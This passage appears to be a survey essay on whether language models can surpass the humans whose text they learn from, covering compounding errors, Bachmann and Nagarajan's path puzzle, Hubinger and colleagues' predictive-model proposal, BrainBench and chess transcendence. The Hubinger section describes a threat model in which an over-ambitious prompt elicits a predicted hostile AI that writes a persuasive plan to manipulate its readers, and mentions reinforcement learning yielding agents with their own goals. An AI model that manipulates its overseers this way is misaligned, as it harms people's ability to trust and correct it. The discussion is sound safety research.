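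Each token carries little information, however. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens can pass on at most 17 bits per token, while its internal state at each step consists of thousands of numbers. Later steps can use that state, but only in layers above the one that produced it.

Byrnes doubts that written reasoning would be enough for truly new ideas. He imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. To understand eigenvectors, you first have to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A student who learns these one at a time finds after a few weeks that sentences which used to be gibberish make sense. But the model's weights never change, so it has to make sense of the textbooks and its own notes from scratch each time it produces a token. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to build on the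 subject, even if the prompt also included the notes of the mathematicians who invented linear algebra.

A commenter replied that the model could write explanations suited to itself, which its early layers could absorb quickly. The stored activations for those explanations would then substitute for updated weights. The commenter thought that current models were bad at this and wasn't sure that training on text would teach it. Byrnes admitted that nobody had run the experiment. The reply shows that the limit on one pass through the network doesn't determine what many passes can do, but Byrnes is right that more tokens don't automatically bring more understanding.

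The limit on a single pass applies to any transformer, including one with post-training. A prompted base model is also limited by its training text, which mostly shows finished work. If you ask it for a physicist's reasoning, it will produce the kind that physicists put on paper, which may leave out most of the steps the model needs. Reinforcement learning, which doesn't use human text as its target, could teach a model to write out those steps.

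### Errors that accumulate over a long text

The AI researcher Yann LeCun is known for the fourth argument, that a model's errors compound as it continues its own output. If each token has a probability *ε* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that a text of *L* tokens contains no error is (1 − *ε*) to the power *L*. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a 1% error rate, at which a text of only 200 tokens very probably contains a mistake. Lower error rates allow much longer texts:

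| Error rate per token | No error in 200 tokens | No error in 2,000 tokens | No error in 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 14% | almost 0% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 82% | 14% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the assumptions that there is only one right answer, word for word, and that a wrong token ruins everything after it. Most writing isn't like this. There are many good ways to write an essay, and someone who makes a mistake halfway through a calculation can notice it and go back.

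Bachmann and Nagarajan make a different objection, that the formula describes a model that has learned a good plan but sometimes fails to carry out a step. A program that checks the steps and backtracks could recover the plan. Suppose a text has 200 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and a checker catches nine in ten errors and makes the model try again. The chance of finishing without an error rises from 13% to about 82%. Errors therefore compound in any language model that continues its own output, but they are a serious limit only where nobody can check the steps.

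More recent theory also makes compounding errors look manageable when errors are rare. Wu and colleagues proved that if a transformer's choices stay within *ε* of those of the algorithm it copies, its expected score over *H* turns differs from the algorithm's by at most *H* × *ε* times the maximum score. With an error of 0.01% and 200 turns, the difference is at most 2% of the maximum. But the transformer has to be this accurate in every situation it could reach, including those that its own mistakes lead to. Training on human text mostly covers the situations that human mistakes lead to, so the argument about compounding errors still partly applies to long pieces of work.

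Bachmann and Nagarajan think a worse problem is that training may never teach the model the right next step. They demonstrated this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead outward from a central point, and the model gets a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, because after that each point has just one way onward. You can find that first step easily by working backwards from the goal.

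During training, the model is given the correct path so far and predicts the next point. It quickly learns to look up the one connection that leads onward, which gives it every point except the first. Because it can predict those points without working backwards, training on them no longer helps it learn how to choose the first one. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on up to 200,000 of these puzzles, until they made no errors on the training examples. On new puzzles of the same size, the models did no better than picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time.

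The model goes wrong at the first step and then follows the wrong path perfectly, so its errors don't accumulate. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to write the path in reverse, even small models solved the puzzle. Training models to predict all the points at once, without seeing the earlier ones, also worked on some of the easier puzzles. The failure therefore comes from how the models learned, and it could affect any language model that learns mainly by predicting the next token.

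A user could get around it in this puzzle by sampling paths until one reached the goal, but harder problems have far too many paths to sample. Asking a language model to work backwards might also help, if its training text contains examples of people doing so.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that novels cause the same problem. An author may have to invent a character's backstory before writing the opening conflict, even if the backstory appears later in the book. A model given the conflict and the backstory can predict the resolution without learning how the author planned all three together. They expect such a model to write arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings, though they say this is hard to test. If they are right, naming a great novelist in the prompt could reproduce the novelist's style, but the model still wouldn't be able to plan the plot.

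## The view that conditioning can reach the best humans but should stop there

Hubinger and colleagues allow that predictors may come to exceed human ability, but they focus more on how much a user should ask for. They think careful prompting can safely produce work well above the level of a typical person, up to the level of the best humans, and they advise against asking for more. Their abstract describes this range as "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities". Their example of a slightly superhuman task is predicting the output of a long research process that people could in principle carry out themselves.

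### Asking for the work of a research group

A user can prompt a model for the result of a project without having it write out the work. For example, the user can describe a researcher starting a project, then have the model continue with what the researcher reports a year later. The max-human proposal does the same with about five years of work by an ideal group.

The prompt has to make a real report the most likely continuation, which is hard. Hubinger and colleagues gave a post-trained GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution. That was a reasonable prediction, since a real article with that title probably wouldn't contain one. When they changed the title to describe the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction presenting the report as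 a full solution. They acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt. The new title changed how the model presented the text, but that isn't evidence that the ideas were any better.

They suggest ruling out jokes and fiction by adding more observations to the prompt. A prompt for an alignment textbook could show the book online on several days, none of them April 1, with detailed reviews and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. Developers could also label training texts with their dates and web addresses, so that a user could ask for a document from a particular site on a particular day.

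### The upper limit and the stopping rule

The reason for stopping at the level of the best humans is that the better a text is, the less likely it may be that a human wrote it. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from top human players in 1990, but from an AI by 2022. The same could happen with research. Suppose a predictor assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a powerful AI already exists and would write a certain document, and a one-in-ten-million chance that people would write it. Given the document, the odds are ten to one that an AI wrote it, so the predictor will usually continue it as an AI would. If no conceivable group of humans could produce the work, an AI is almost the only explanation left. Nobody knows what this imagined AI would want, and it might write a persuasive alignment plan to manipulate its readers. Even a model far from superintelligent could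 do harm by imitating such an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues also advise against asking for more than the model can do, even when people could do it. They want prompts to stay on the "capability elicitation frontier", where a prompt asks for exactly as much as the model can do. To find it, they would list prompts from most to least likely, measure how well the model performs with each, and stop when performance no longer improves.

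The list below is invented and covers one model. It assumes that the chance that an AI wrote the document is one in a million for every prompt. The last column gives the share of answers that expert graders accept.

| What the prompt presents | Chance that people would write it | Probability that the author is an AI | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post by an enthusiast | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 22% |
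| A paper by a leading researcher | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 45% |
| A strong group's report after one year | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 61% |
| The same group's report after five ideal years | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 61% |
| A theory that is almost certainly beyond any human group | 1 in 10 million | 91% | 61% |

On this view, the user should choose the report after one year. Asking for five years' work, or for the theory, gets answers of the same quality, because the model is already doing as well as it can. But these requests raise the probability of an AI author from 1% to 9% or 91%. Hubinger and colleagues accept that asking for too much will often elicit the best a model can do, but they object that it adds risk without adding ability. For the same reason, they think it is a bad idea to ask for a full solution to alignment before a model can produce one.

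If a better model scored 75% with the five-year prompt, the user could move down to that prompt. The user should avoid the last prompt whatever the model scores with it.

Careful prompting can raise the safe limit from the median human toward the best human by making an AI author less likely. For example, the prompt could mention that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, which would give the researchers years in which nobody could build a powerful AI. The one in a million in the table represents the possibility that such an AI already exists in secret. Adding details like this to the prompt can't rule out that possibility, because the AI could have faked the news.

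Hubinger and colleagues concede that their method doesn't scale indefinitely, and they know of no safe way to elicit abilities beyond those of the best humans. They hope that the first models capable of transforming the world will have abilities below that limit, and that people can use them to help align the next generation. This assumes that human-level research is enough to align those later models.

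### Predicting years of work that nobody did

One way to get work that doesn't exist yet is to prompt a model for text from the future. If a model could predict what alignment researchers will have posted online by 2050, people could read it now. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that the models of 2023 instead predicted what somebody today would write while claiming to be in 2050. They asked a post-trained GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, and it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The results were erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted one about snowy weather in New York in July. This is weak evidence, especially about base models. But if a model only predicts what people would write today, a user can only get work from it that could plausibly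 exist now.

Training on text in date order might help, because the model would always be predicting text written later than anything it had seen. But most of those predictions would be only a short time ahead, so the model might learn to predict next week's text without learning to predict text from 2050.

Hudson (2024), one of the co-authors, accepts in *The Case for Predictive Models* that models may need extra training to predict hypothetical situations, but notes that other uses of predictors don't require this. For example, a person could propose several plans and have the model predict the outcome of each. The model would then only have to forecast better than people do, and wouldn't need to predict future scientific progress.

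A harder problem is that the model has to make any discovery the group would have made, because a good prediction of the group's report has to contain it. Byrnes's doubts about imitating years of learning apply here. Hubinger and colleagues expect that models will need to write out their reasoning, but their safety argument limits how much work a user can chain together. One of their precautions is to have each run cover only a short period, which leaves little time for anyone to build a powerful AI. If the user puts a year's worth of results from one run into the prompt for another, the model has to account for a year of research appearing overnight, and a likely explanation is that an AI produced it.

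They suggest dividing the problem among many parallel runs instead. This could work well for many independent experiments, but five one-year projects can't replace a five-year project if each year's question depends on the previous year's answer. Max human was attractive largely because of those extra years, so this precaution gives up much of the benefit.

Predicting human reasoning may also be an inefficient way for a model to reason. People divide problems into parts that are easy for people, but different parts may be easy for a model. A prompt could describe researchers whose strengths match the model's, but such researchers would seem more likely to be AIs. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem.

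Prompting alone therefore seems unlikely to get several years of a group's work out of a single model, at least when the discoveries build on each other. A few months of a good group's work is a more plausible target, and would still be well above the median human's work.

### Finding the point to stop

To follow the stopping rule, the user has to measure performance, which carries some of the risk the rule is meant to avoid. With 100 graded answers to the one-year prompt in the table, the standard error of the 61% is about five percentage points, so the user could easily miss a real improvement of three points. More answers would make the estimate more precise, but each has a 1% chance of being what the model predicts an AI would write. If those chances are independent, the chance of getting at least one such answer in 100 is about 63%. The user also has to try the five-year prompt, with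 its 9% risk, just to learn that it's no better. These risks matter a great deal if, as Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume, reading even one answer from a predicted hostile superintelligence would be fatal.

They point out that the chances may not be independent. The user may be unsure whether hostile AIs are likely while the model assigns near certainty to one possibility. Then either all the answers are safe or none are, and drawing more of them doesn't add to the risk. A program could also grade answers to some problems without anyone reading them, but Hubinger and colleagues say we know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs we might want from a powerful AI.

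People therefore have to judge most research themselves, and their mistakes could make the user stop too early or too late. If the graders can't follow the best answers, the score may level off while the answers are still improving. If the less likely prompts only make the answers more persuasive, the score may keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Stopping too early wastes some of the model's ability, but stopping too late adds the risk the rule is meant to avoid.

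Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thought that people could still understand the models of late 2025 by reviewing their work directly, but that this would become unreliable for systems smarter than their overseers. If so, the frontier is easiest to find for models of ordinary human ability and hardest to find near the level of the best humans, where going too far is most dangerous.

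A critic who commented on *The Case for Predictive Models* argued that conditioning has an advantage over reinforcement learning only if the user understands what situation the prompt makes the model predict. Someone who keeps rewording a prompt until the answers look better loses that understanding and is more or less doing reinforcement learning. This objection is much stronger against thousands of small rewordings than against five prompts written in advance. But the critic also thought it was hard to know what a model infers from any prompt, and the ARC example supports this. The new title may have made the model more likely to predict competent authors, or only authors who make big claims.

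### What the authors have revised

Hudson reported in 2024 that the paper's ideas had mostly not caught on and that even its authors had largely moved on to other areas, but was still confident in predictive models. The critic replied that careful conditioning would get less out of a model than ordinary post-training. If post-training could make one model good enough to speed up safety research tenfold, careful conditioning might not reach that level until two generations later. Developers would have to agree to wait for the later model, which would be much smarter and therefore more dangerous. Hudson agreed with most of the criticisms as they applied to the language models of the time, but expected developers to build the bigger models anyway and wanted to prepare for the problems those models would bring.

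Hubinger thinks the argument that prediction is a relatively safe training objective has held up well. At the start of 2024, he gave a 5 to 10% chance that scaling up pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment, and by late 2025 he had lowered this to 1 to 5%.

He also still believes the argument about AI authors, but he now applies it to post-training. A weak model is bad at writing what a superintelligent AI would write, so reinforcement learning favours other characters. As the underlying predictor improves, it imitates a superintelligent AI better, and reinforcement learning starts to favour that character. If this is right, a model could end up imitating such an AI even if no user ever asks for too much in a prompt.

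Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which could produce agents that pursue their own goals. He still thinks using models to automate alignment research is a very good plan. But he argues that people also need to work on the hardest problems themselves, because they may have to solve some of them before they can trust an automated researcher, and because there may not be time to leave everything until the end.

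## Whether skill at predicting text is skill at the work the text reports

All three views assume some connection between predicting text well and doing the work the text describes. Small language models beat people at predicting ordinary web text while still poor at most other tasks, so skill at prediction doesn't guarantee skill at the work. In later tests, models predict the part of a text that reports a scientific finding, and success there is stronger evidence that a model can do the work.

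### Two guessing games from 2022

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first game, a player guessed the most likely next token in a random passage, saw the right answer, then guessed the next one. The score was top-1 accuracy, the share of first guesses that were right. The 60 players were staff and advisors of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and members of a Facebook group, who earned $30 an hour. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, got 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, a model 1,400 times smaller, also beat every player.

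Five hours of practice made little difference. The seven players who each made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. The models might have seen some of the passages in training, so Shlegeris and colleagues tested three of the models on another collection, the Pile. GPT-Neo-125M scored 48% there, the larger GPT-Neo-1.3B 55% and GPT-J-6B 58%, and each did equally well on passages it had trained on and passages it hadn't.

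A bigger problem was that the players didn't know how the models' vocabulary splits words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only the tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because the players had struggled with tokens or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

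The second game estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 participants compared two at a time. They read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next one. One was the real next token and the other came from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Participants then rated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%.

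With enough of these comparisons, we can calculate the probability a reader gives the real word. Suppose the real word is "cat", and a reader thinks "dog" is half as likely as "cat", "car" is a quarter as likely, and nothing else is possible. The reader's probability for "cat" is then 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum in the denominator from about ten alternatives for each passage, weighted to correct for how often GPT-2 small suggests each one. They also had to assume that all participants would give each word the same probability.

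People did worse on this measure than every model tested, including a toy model with two layers. But the estimate came from 1,640 answers about only 120 tokens, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. Log loss also penalizes overconfidence heavily, and Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result is probably because people are bad at giving probabilities. After peer review, one of them thought the original version had slightly overstated the results, but was still confident that people do much worse than the smallest base models anyone uses in practice.

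Commenters on the online version, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, objected that the best Go players had trained for years before facing AlphaGo, while the people playing this prediction game were beginners. One argued that the brain constantly predicts what it will see and hear, and that an unfamiliar game can't measure this ability. Another replied that the brain probably learns to predict what matters to people, such as what a speaker means, rather than which of several equivalent words the speaker will choose.

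People read predictable words faster, so researchers can use reading speed to study prediction without a game. Oh and Linzen (2026) review this research in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. Better language models used to match human reading times more closely, but since about 2022 better models have matched them less closely, because they predict text much better than readers do. This supports the 2022 result with evidence from reading, which people have practised all their lives. However, reading times measure prediction only indirectly, and they come from ordinary readers who aren't trying to predict as well as they can.

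### How a worse reasoner can be a better predictor

Oh and Linzen's explanation is memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model that has learned where Elvis Presley was born can predict "Tupelo" in a sentence where the word would surprise many readers. Models also keep a near-perfect record of the text so far, so they can predict a name that last appeared thousands of words earlier.

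Another reason is that a writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to spread its probability correctly over all the ways people might continue it. Much of the training loss comes from word choice and sentence structure, which matter little for most uses of a model.

Small gains on common tokens can therefore hide a complete failure on the few that matter. The table compares the probability that an invented person and an invented model each give to the right token in a passage of 100 tokens, five of which contain the reasoning.

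| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on each of the 95 easy tokens | 30% | 40% |
| Loss on the easy tokens | 114.4 | 87.0 |
| Probability on each of the 5 reasoning tokens | 80% | 5% |
| Loss on the reasoning tokens | 1.1 | 15.0 |
| Total loss | 115.5 | 102.0 |
| Perplexity | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The model is the better predictor, but if the person and the model each had to fill in the five reasoning tokens by sampling from their own probabilities, the person would get all five right 33% of the time and the model about once in three million attempts. The model would still have the lower total loss if it gave each reasoning token a probability of only 0.4%. The same thing happened in practice when Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned every step of a path puzzle except the first.

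Neither people's poor scores in the guessing games nor a model's excellent average shows how well they reason. A better test of a model's grasp of science is how well it predicts the tokens that express the science.

### Recognising the real result of an experiment

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used a test called BrainBench. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. They might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases", and they also changed anything else in the abstract that would give the altered result away. The test-taker had to pick the original.

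On 200 of these pairs, 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4% correct, where guessing would give 50%. The average was 66.2% for answers from experts who rated their knowledge of the item in the top 20%. The language models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts' overall average. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

Luo and colleagues told the model, in a line before each abstract, that it was a neuroscientist. They then measured the perplexity of both versions and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the models never wrote an answer. Base models, which are pure predictors, did better than versions of the same models trained to chat or follow instructions. This makes BrainBench unusually relevant to the dispute over prompting. Performance improved by another 3% with BrainGPT, a base model fine-tuned on 1.3 billion tokens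 of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022.

The models also seem to have learned more than expert opinion. The difficulty of an item for models had a correlation of only 0.15 with its difficulty for experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. If the models had merely absorbed experts' intuitions from the literature, they should have found the same items hard as experts did. Noise in the human scores may explain some of the gap between the two correlations, but the low correlation with experts is what you would expect if the models had learned from thousands of reported results, as the argument from latent causes predicts.

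Luo and colleagues checked whether the models' training data had included the answers. A memorised passage has low perplexity even when it is hard to compress by ordinary means, and BrainBench abstracts showed no sign of this, unlike the Gettysburg Address. But this check might miss an abstract that appeared only once in the training data, because for models with known training data, it gave similar values for scientific articles that were in the training set and articles that weren't. Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on papers from January 2023 than on papers from October, although the earlier papers were more likely to have appeared online beforehand. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and all the test items, and it still beat the experts.

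It is less clear what the test measures. Researchers write an abstract's opening after they know the result, and may choose background that leads up to it. Luo and colleagues showed that the models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the altered result, so the models do use the rest of the abstract. But this comparison can't distinguish understanding the method from picking up hints in the background.

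*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) adds to this doubt, because models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. A perfect model would choose the same abstract in either direction, since the probability of a whole text is the same whether you multiply the probabilities of its words from the front or from the back. But the finding suggests that a model can do well on the test by recognizing which abstracts are coherent, without working forward from a method to its result as a scientist planning an experiment must.

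### Predicting which research idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, considered BrainBench too easy because even a small fine-tuned model scores over 80%. Experts didn't find it easy, but Wen and colleagues' own test does remove the hints that an abstract might contain. They gave models a research goal and summaries, without results, of two competing ideas, such as two ways to get around a chatbot's safety training. The models had to predict which idea did better on more of the benchmarks in the original paper.

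The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it summaries of relevant papers from before the same date. This system got 77% right. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got about 52%, even with the same papers and the best of ten prompts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better.

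Those scores may understate the untuned models' ability. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under this rule, a model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, not 50%. Even allowing for this, prompting alone was far less effective than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have only brought out an existing ability, but the 6,000 pairs could also have taught the model something about which ideas tend to win. In either case, the model reached 77% through further training rather than conditioning.

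For a human comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs from their own areas. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The fine-tuned system was right on 29 of the same pairs (64.4%). Picking out the best researcher on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 27 (60%), two fewer than the system.

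Wen and colleagues tested whether the system did well by learning that papers usually report their own new method as the winner. Its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model propose hundreds of other superficial features. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winning idea had the feature being tested and 68.5% when it didn't, so the system may rely on such features somewhat.

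Another test used 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system got 21 comparisons right, or 63.6%. This is encouraging, but someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

A larger study suggests that small models can learn this skill too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, while GPT-5, without this fine-tuning, was right 61.1% of the time. But their main test set came from the same years as the training set, so the fine-tuned model had learned from results as recent as the ones it was predicting. The comparison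 is therefore a weaker test of foresight than Wen and colleagues'.

In both studies, the most accurate models gave only a verdict. GPT-4.1 was 48% accurate after training on explanations it had written itself, compared with 77% after training on outcomes alone. Mule and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, which produced a model that explained its choices and got 71.35% right. A model can therefore pick the winner even if it explains the choice poorly or not at all.

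### Discoveries made after the training text ends

These tests all supply the possible answers. Some tests from 2026 require more than choosing among given answers, and they use only research newer than the model's training data, so that the model can't recall the answer.

*InquiTree* (2026) tests AI agents on lines of scientific inquiry reconstructed from 30 published papers. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cut-off date than on earlier ones. This suggests that some of the models' apparent research ability was memory. However, the newer papers may also have been harder, and some of the cut-off dates are estimates because companies don't always disclose them.

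*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tests models on discoveries published after their cut-off dates. A second model audits the answers for the name of any system, dataset or paper that didn't exist before the cut-off. If an answer contains no names, the auditor passes it without further checks. This would catch a model that names a new system, but not one that has seen a result and repeats it in general terms. Such leaks would make models look better at forecasting, so they can't explain the finding in the title.

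The models in such tests are usually commercial systems with post-training, so we can't tell from a poor result what a base model could do. A cleaner test is to train a model from scratch on text chosen so that the answers can't be in it. Luo and colleagues trained a small neuroscience model in nearly this way. Its success shows that ordinary scientific literature contains enough information for a model to beat experts at recognising new results, though this model only had to choose between two finished abstracts.

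### From choosing a result to producing one

Choosing the correct result from two options is much easier than writing it. Suppose a base model gives the true results passage of an abstract a probability of one in a million, and the altered passage one in four million. The model chooses correctly because it gives the true passage the higher probability. But if a user deletes the passage and lets the model fill the gap, it will write the true one only about once in a million attempts. It will get the finding right more often than that, because other wordings could report the same finding, but the test score doesn't measure how much more often.

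The difference disappears when there are only a few possible results, as in the earlier ammonia example, because the user can read the prediction from the probabilities. BrainBench is good evidence that base models can beat individual experts at this kind of forecasting, but not that they can beat max human, because Luo and colleagues compared them with experts answering alone rather than with a group that had years to study the question.

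How the user asks also matters. Luo and colleagues could measure perplexity because they had access to the models' weights, and they warn that asking a model for its judgement in words may be less reliable. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question might therefore not see the ability that BrainBench measured.

Recognition can still help produce work if something else supplies the candidates. Suppose a researcher has eight ideas and a model compares them in a three-round knockout tournament. If the model picks the better idea 77% of the time in every comparison, the best idea wins the tournament 46% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the researcher chose at random. That could save months of work. But if all eight ideas are bad, the model can only choose the least bad one. Someone also has to think of the question and design the experiment, and BrainBench takes both from the original paper.

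*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several universities, tests this division of labour. Language models predicted the results of possible changes to AI systems, using over 2,600 records of real experiments. In automated research with a fixed budget for choosing experiments, adding knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and adding knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%. This knowledge could also help the models rank the options more than switching models or allowing longer reasoning. Better predictions led to better results in this system, but the predictions improved because the models had evidence from new experiments, and the system still had to run the experiments it chose.

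## How a model can outperform every author it learned from

In the last few tests, models beat experts at judging answers and ideas supplied by others. A model can also write better answers than any author it learned from, even if nobody tells it which answers are good. This is surprising because copying an expert usually isn't enough to surpass one. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a general rule that a program can surpass the expert it copies only if it has an environment where it can try things out and collect rewards. Zhang and colleagues used neither an environment nor rewards when they trained three chess models on the games of fairly weak players, and two of the models played better than anyone in the training data.

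### Why an exact imitator can't beat its best source

Suppose that *k* experts answer a set of questions. An expert may answer the same question differently on different days, so each expert *f*ᵢ has a probability of giving each possible answer. A reward gives every answer a score, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R(*f*) is the average score of *f* over the test questions. If *f̂* is the model that learned from the experts, transcendence means that

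R(*f̂*) > max(R(*f*₁), …, R(*f*ₖ))

In words, the model's average score is higher than the best expert's.

Zhang and colleagues imagine producing the training text by picking a question at random, picking an expert at random, and recording the expert's answer. The model with the lowest possible log loss on this text gives each answer its average probability across the experts. If three experts give the right answer to some question with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 80%, the model gives it 50%. At temperature 1, the model's expected score on that question is therefore the average of the three experts' expected scores. The same is true of every other question, so it is true of the whole test:

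R(*f̂*) = (R(*f*₁) + … + R(*f*ₖ)) / *k*

An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so the model can at most tie with the best expert, and only if all the experts are equally good.

The proof assumes that the model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern, so the limit it proves doesn't come from a shortage of data or computing power. It also assumes that all the experts face the same questions and are equally likely to answer them. But specialists don't meet those two conditions, because a lawyer answers more questions about law than a cryptographer does.

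The proof also applies only to an exact imitator. A comment under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested that a network might fail to learn some human quirks unrelated to the subject. Such a network could do better than the people it imitates because it wouldn't reproduce those quirks.

### What low temperature changes

Dividing the network's raw scores by the temperature is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares the probabilities before rescaling. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the experts, although the answer with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half of them.

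Suppose each question has seven possible answers, and each expert gives the right one 40% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over the six wrong answers, each wrong answer has a probability of 10%. The right answer is always the most probable, even though the experts are usually wrong. Now suppose instead that a shared misconception leads experts to give the same wrong answer 50% of the time, and the remaining 10% is spread over the other five wrong answers. The experts are still right 40% of the time, but the most probable answer is always wrong. The table shows how often the model is right in each case.

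| Temperature | Errors spread evenly | Half of all answers share one misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 10% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing its most probable answer would beat every expert. Lowering the temperature therefore helps only when the most common answers are good.

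Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can beat a single expert who knows the answers but sometimes picks an answer at random. This works only because the expert is inconsistent. Suppose an expert always answers the same 40% of the questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others. A model that learned from this expert alone would score 40% at any temperature. With three such experts, whose knowledge and errors are independent, the most common answer is right 47% of the time if we break ties at random. With a hundred, it is right almost every time.

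Sampling at low temperature partly answers the earlier argument that a model's proofs can't be better than people's. If 30% of people make a mistake in the third line of a proof, a perfect predictor near temperature zero writes what the other 70% write, as long as they mostly write the same thing.

The gain can be large over a long piece of work. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, and people get each step right 95% of the time, independently of the other steps. Only 8% of their proofs contain no mistakes. A model that always takes the most common step makes no mistakes, even though most people would have taken each of those steps.

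### Chess models that play better than their training games

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess because ratings make it easy to tell who is better. They drew games from about a billion played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. They didn't give the models a board, the players' ratings or the rules.

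To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues first rated three levels of the chess program Stockfish to use as opponents. They had the levels play several hundred games against bots that imitate human players, which gave ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model then played 100 games against each level. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Lichess doesn't let people make illegal moves, so this rule probably lowered the models' ratings, if anything.

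At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, that is nearly 500 points above the best player in its data, and a player with that advantage should win more than nine games in ten. These two models surpassed the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the proof implies, and the third model didn't do so at any temperature.

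A rating of 1500 is close to the Lichess average, which *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) puts at 1525. The paper reports that only 5% of players are rated below 1000, so the first model learned from some of the weakest players on the site and played like an average one.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the first model had played at low temperature and compared each of its moves with 100 moves drawn from the same model at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. Stockfish rated the low-temperature move best 30% of the time, compared with 23% for the moves at temperature 1. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably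 well until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. For positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games, they measured the entropy of the moves people chose, from 0 if everyone made the same move to 1 if all legal moves were equally common. Entropy was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in those of players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't differ from a 2000-rated player in the same way.

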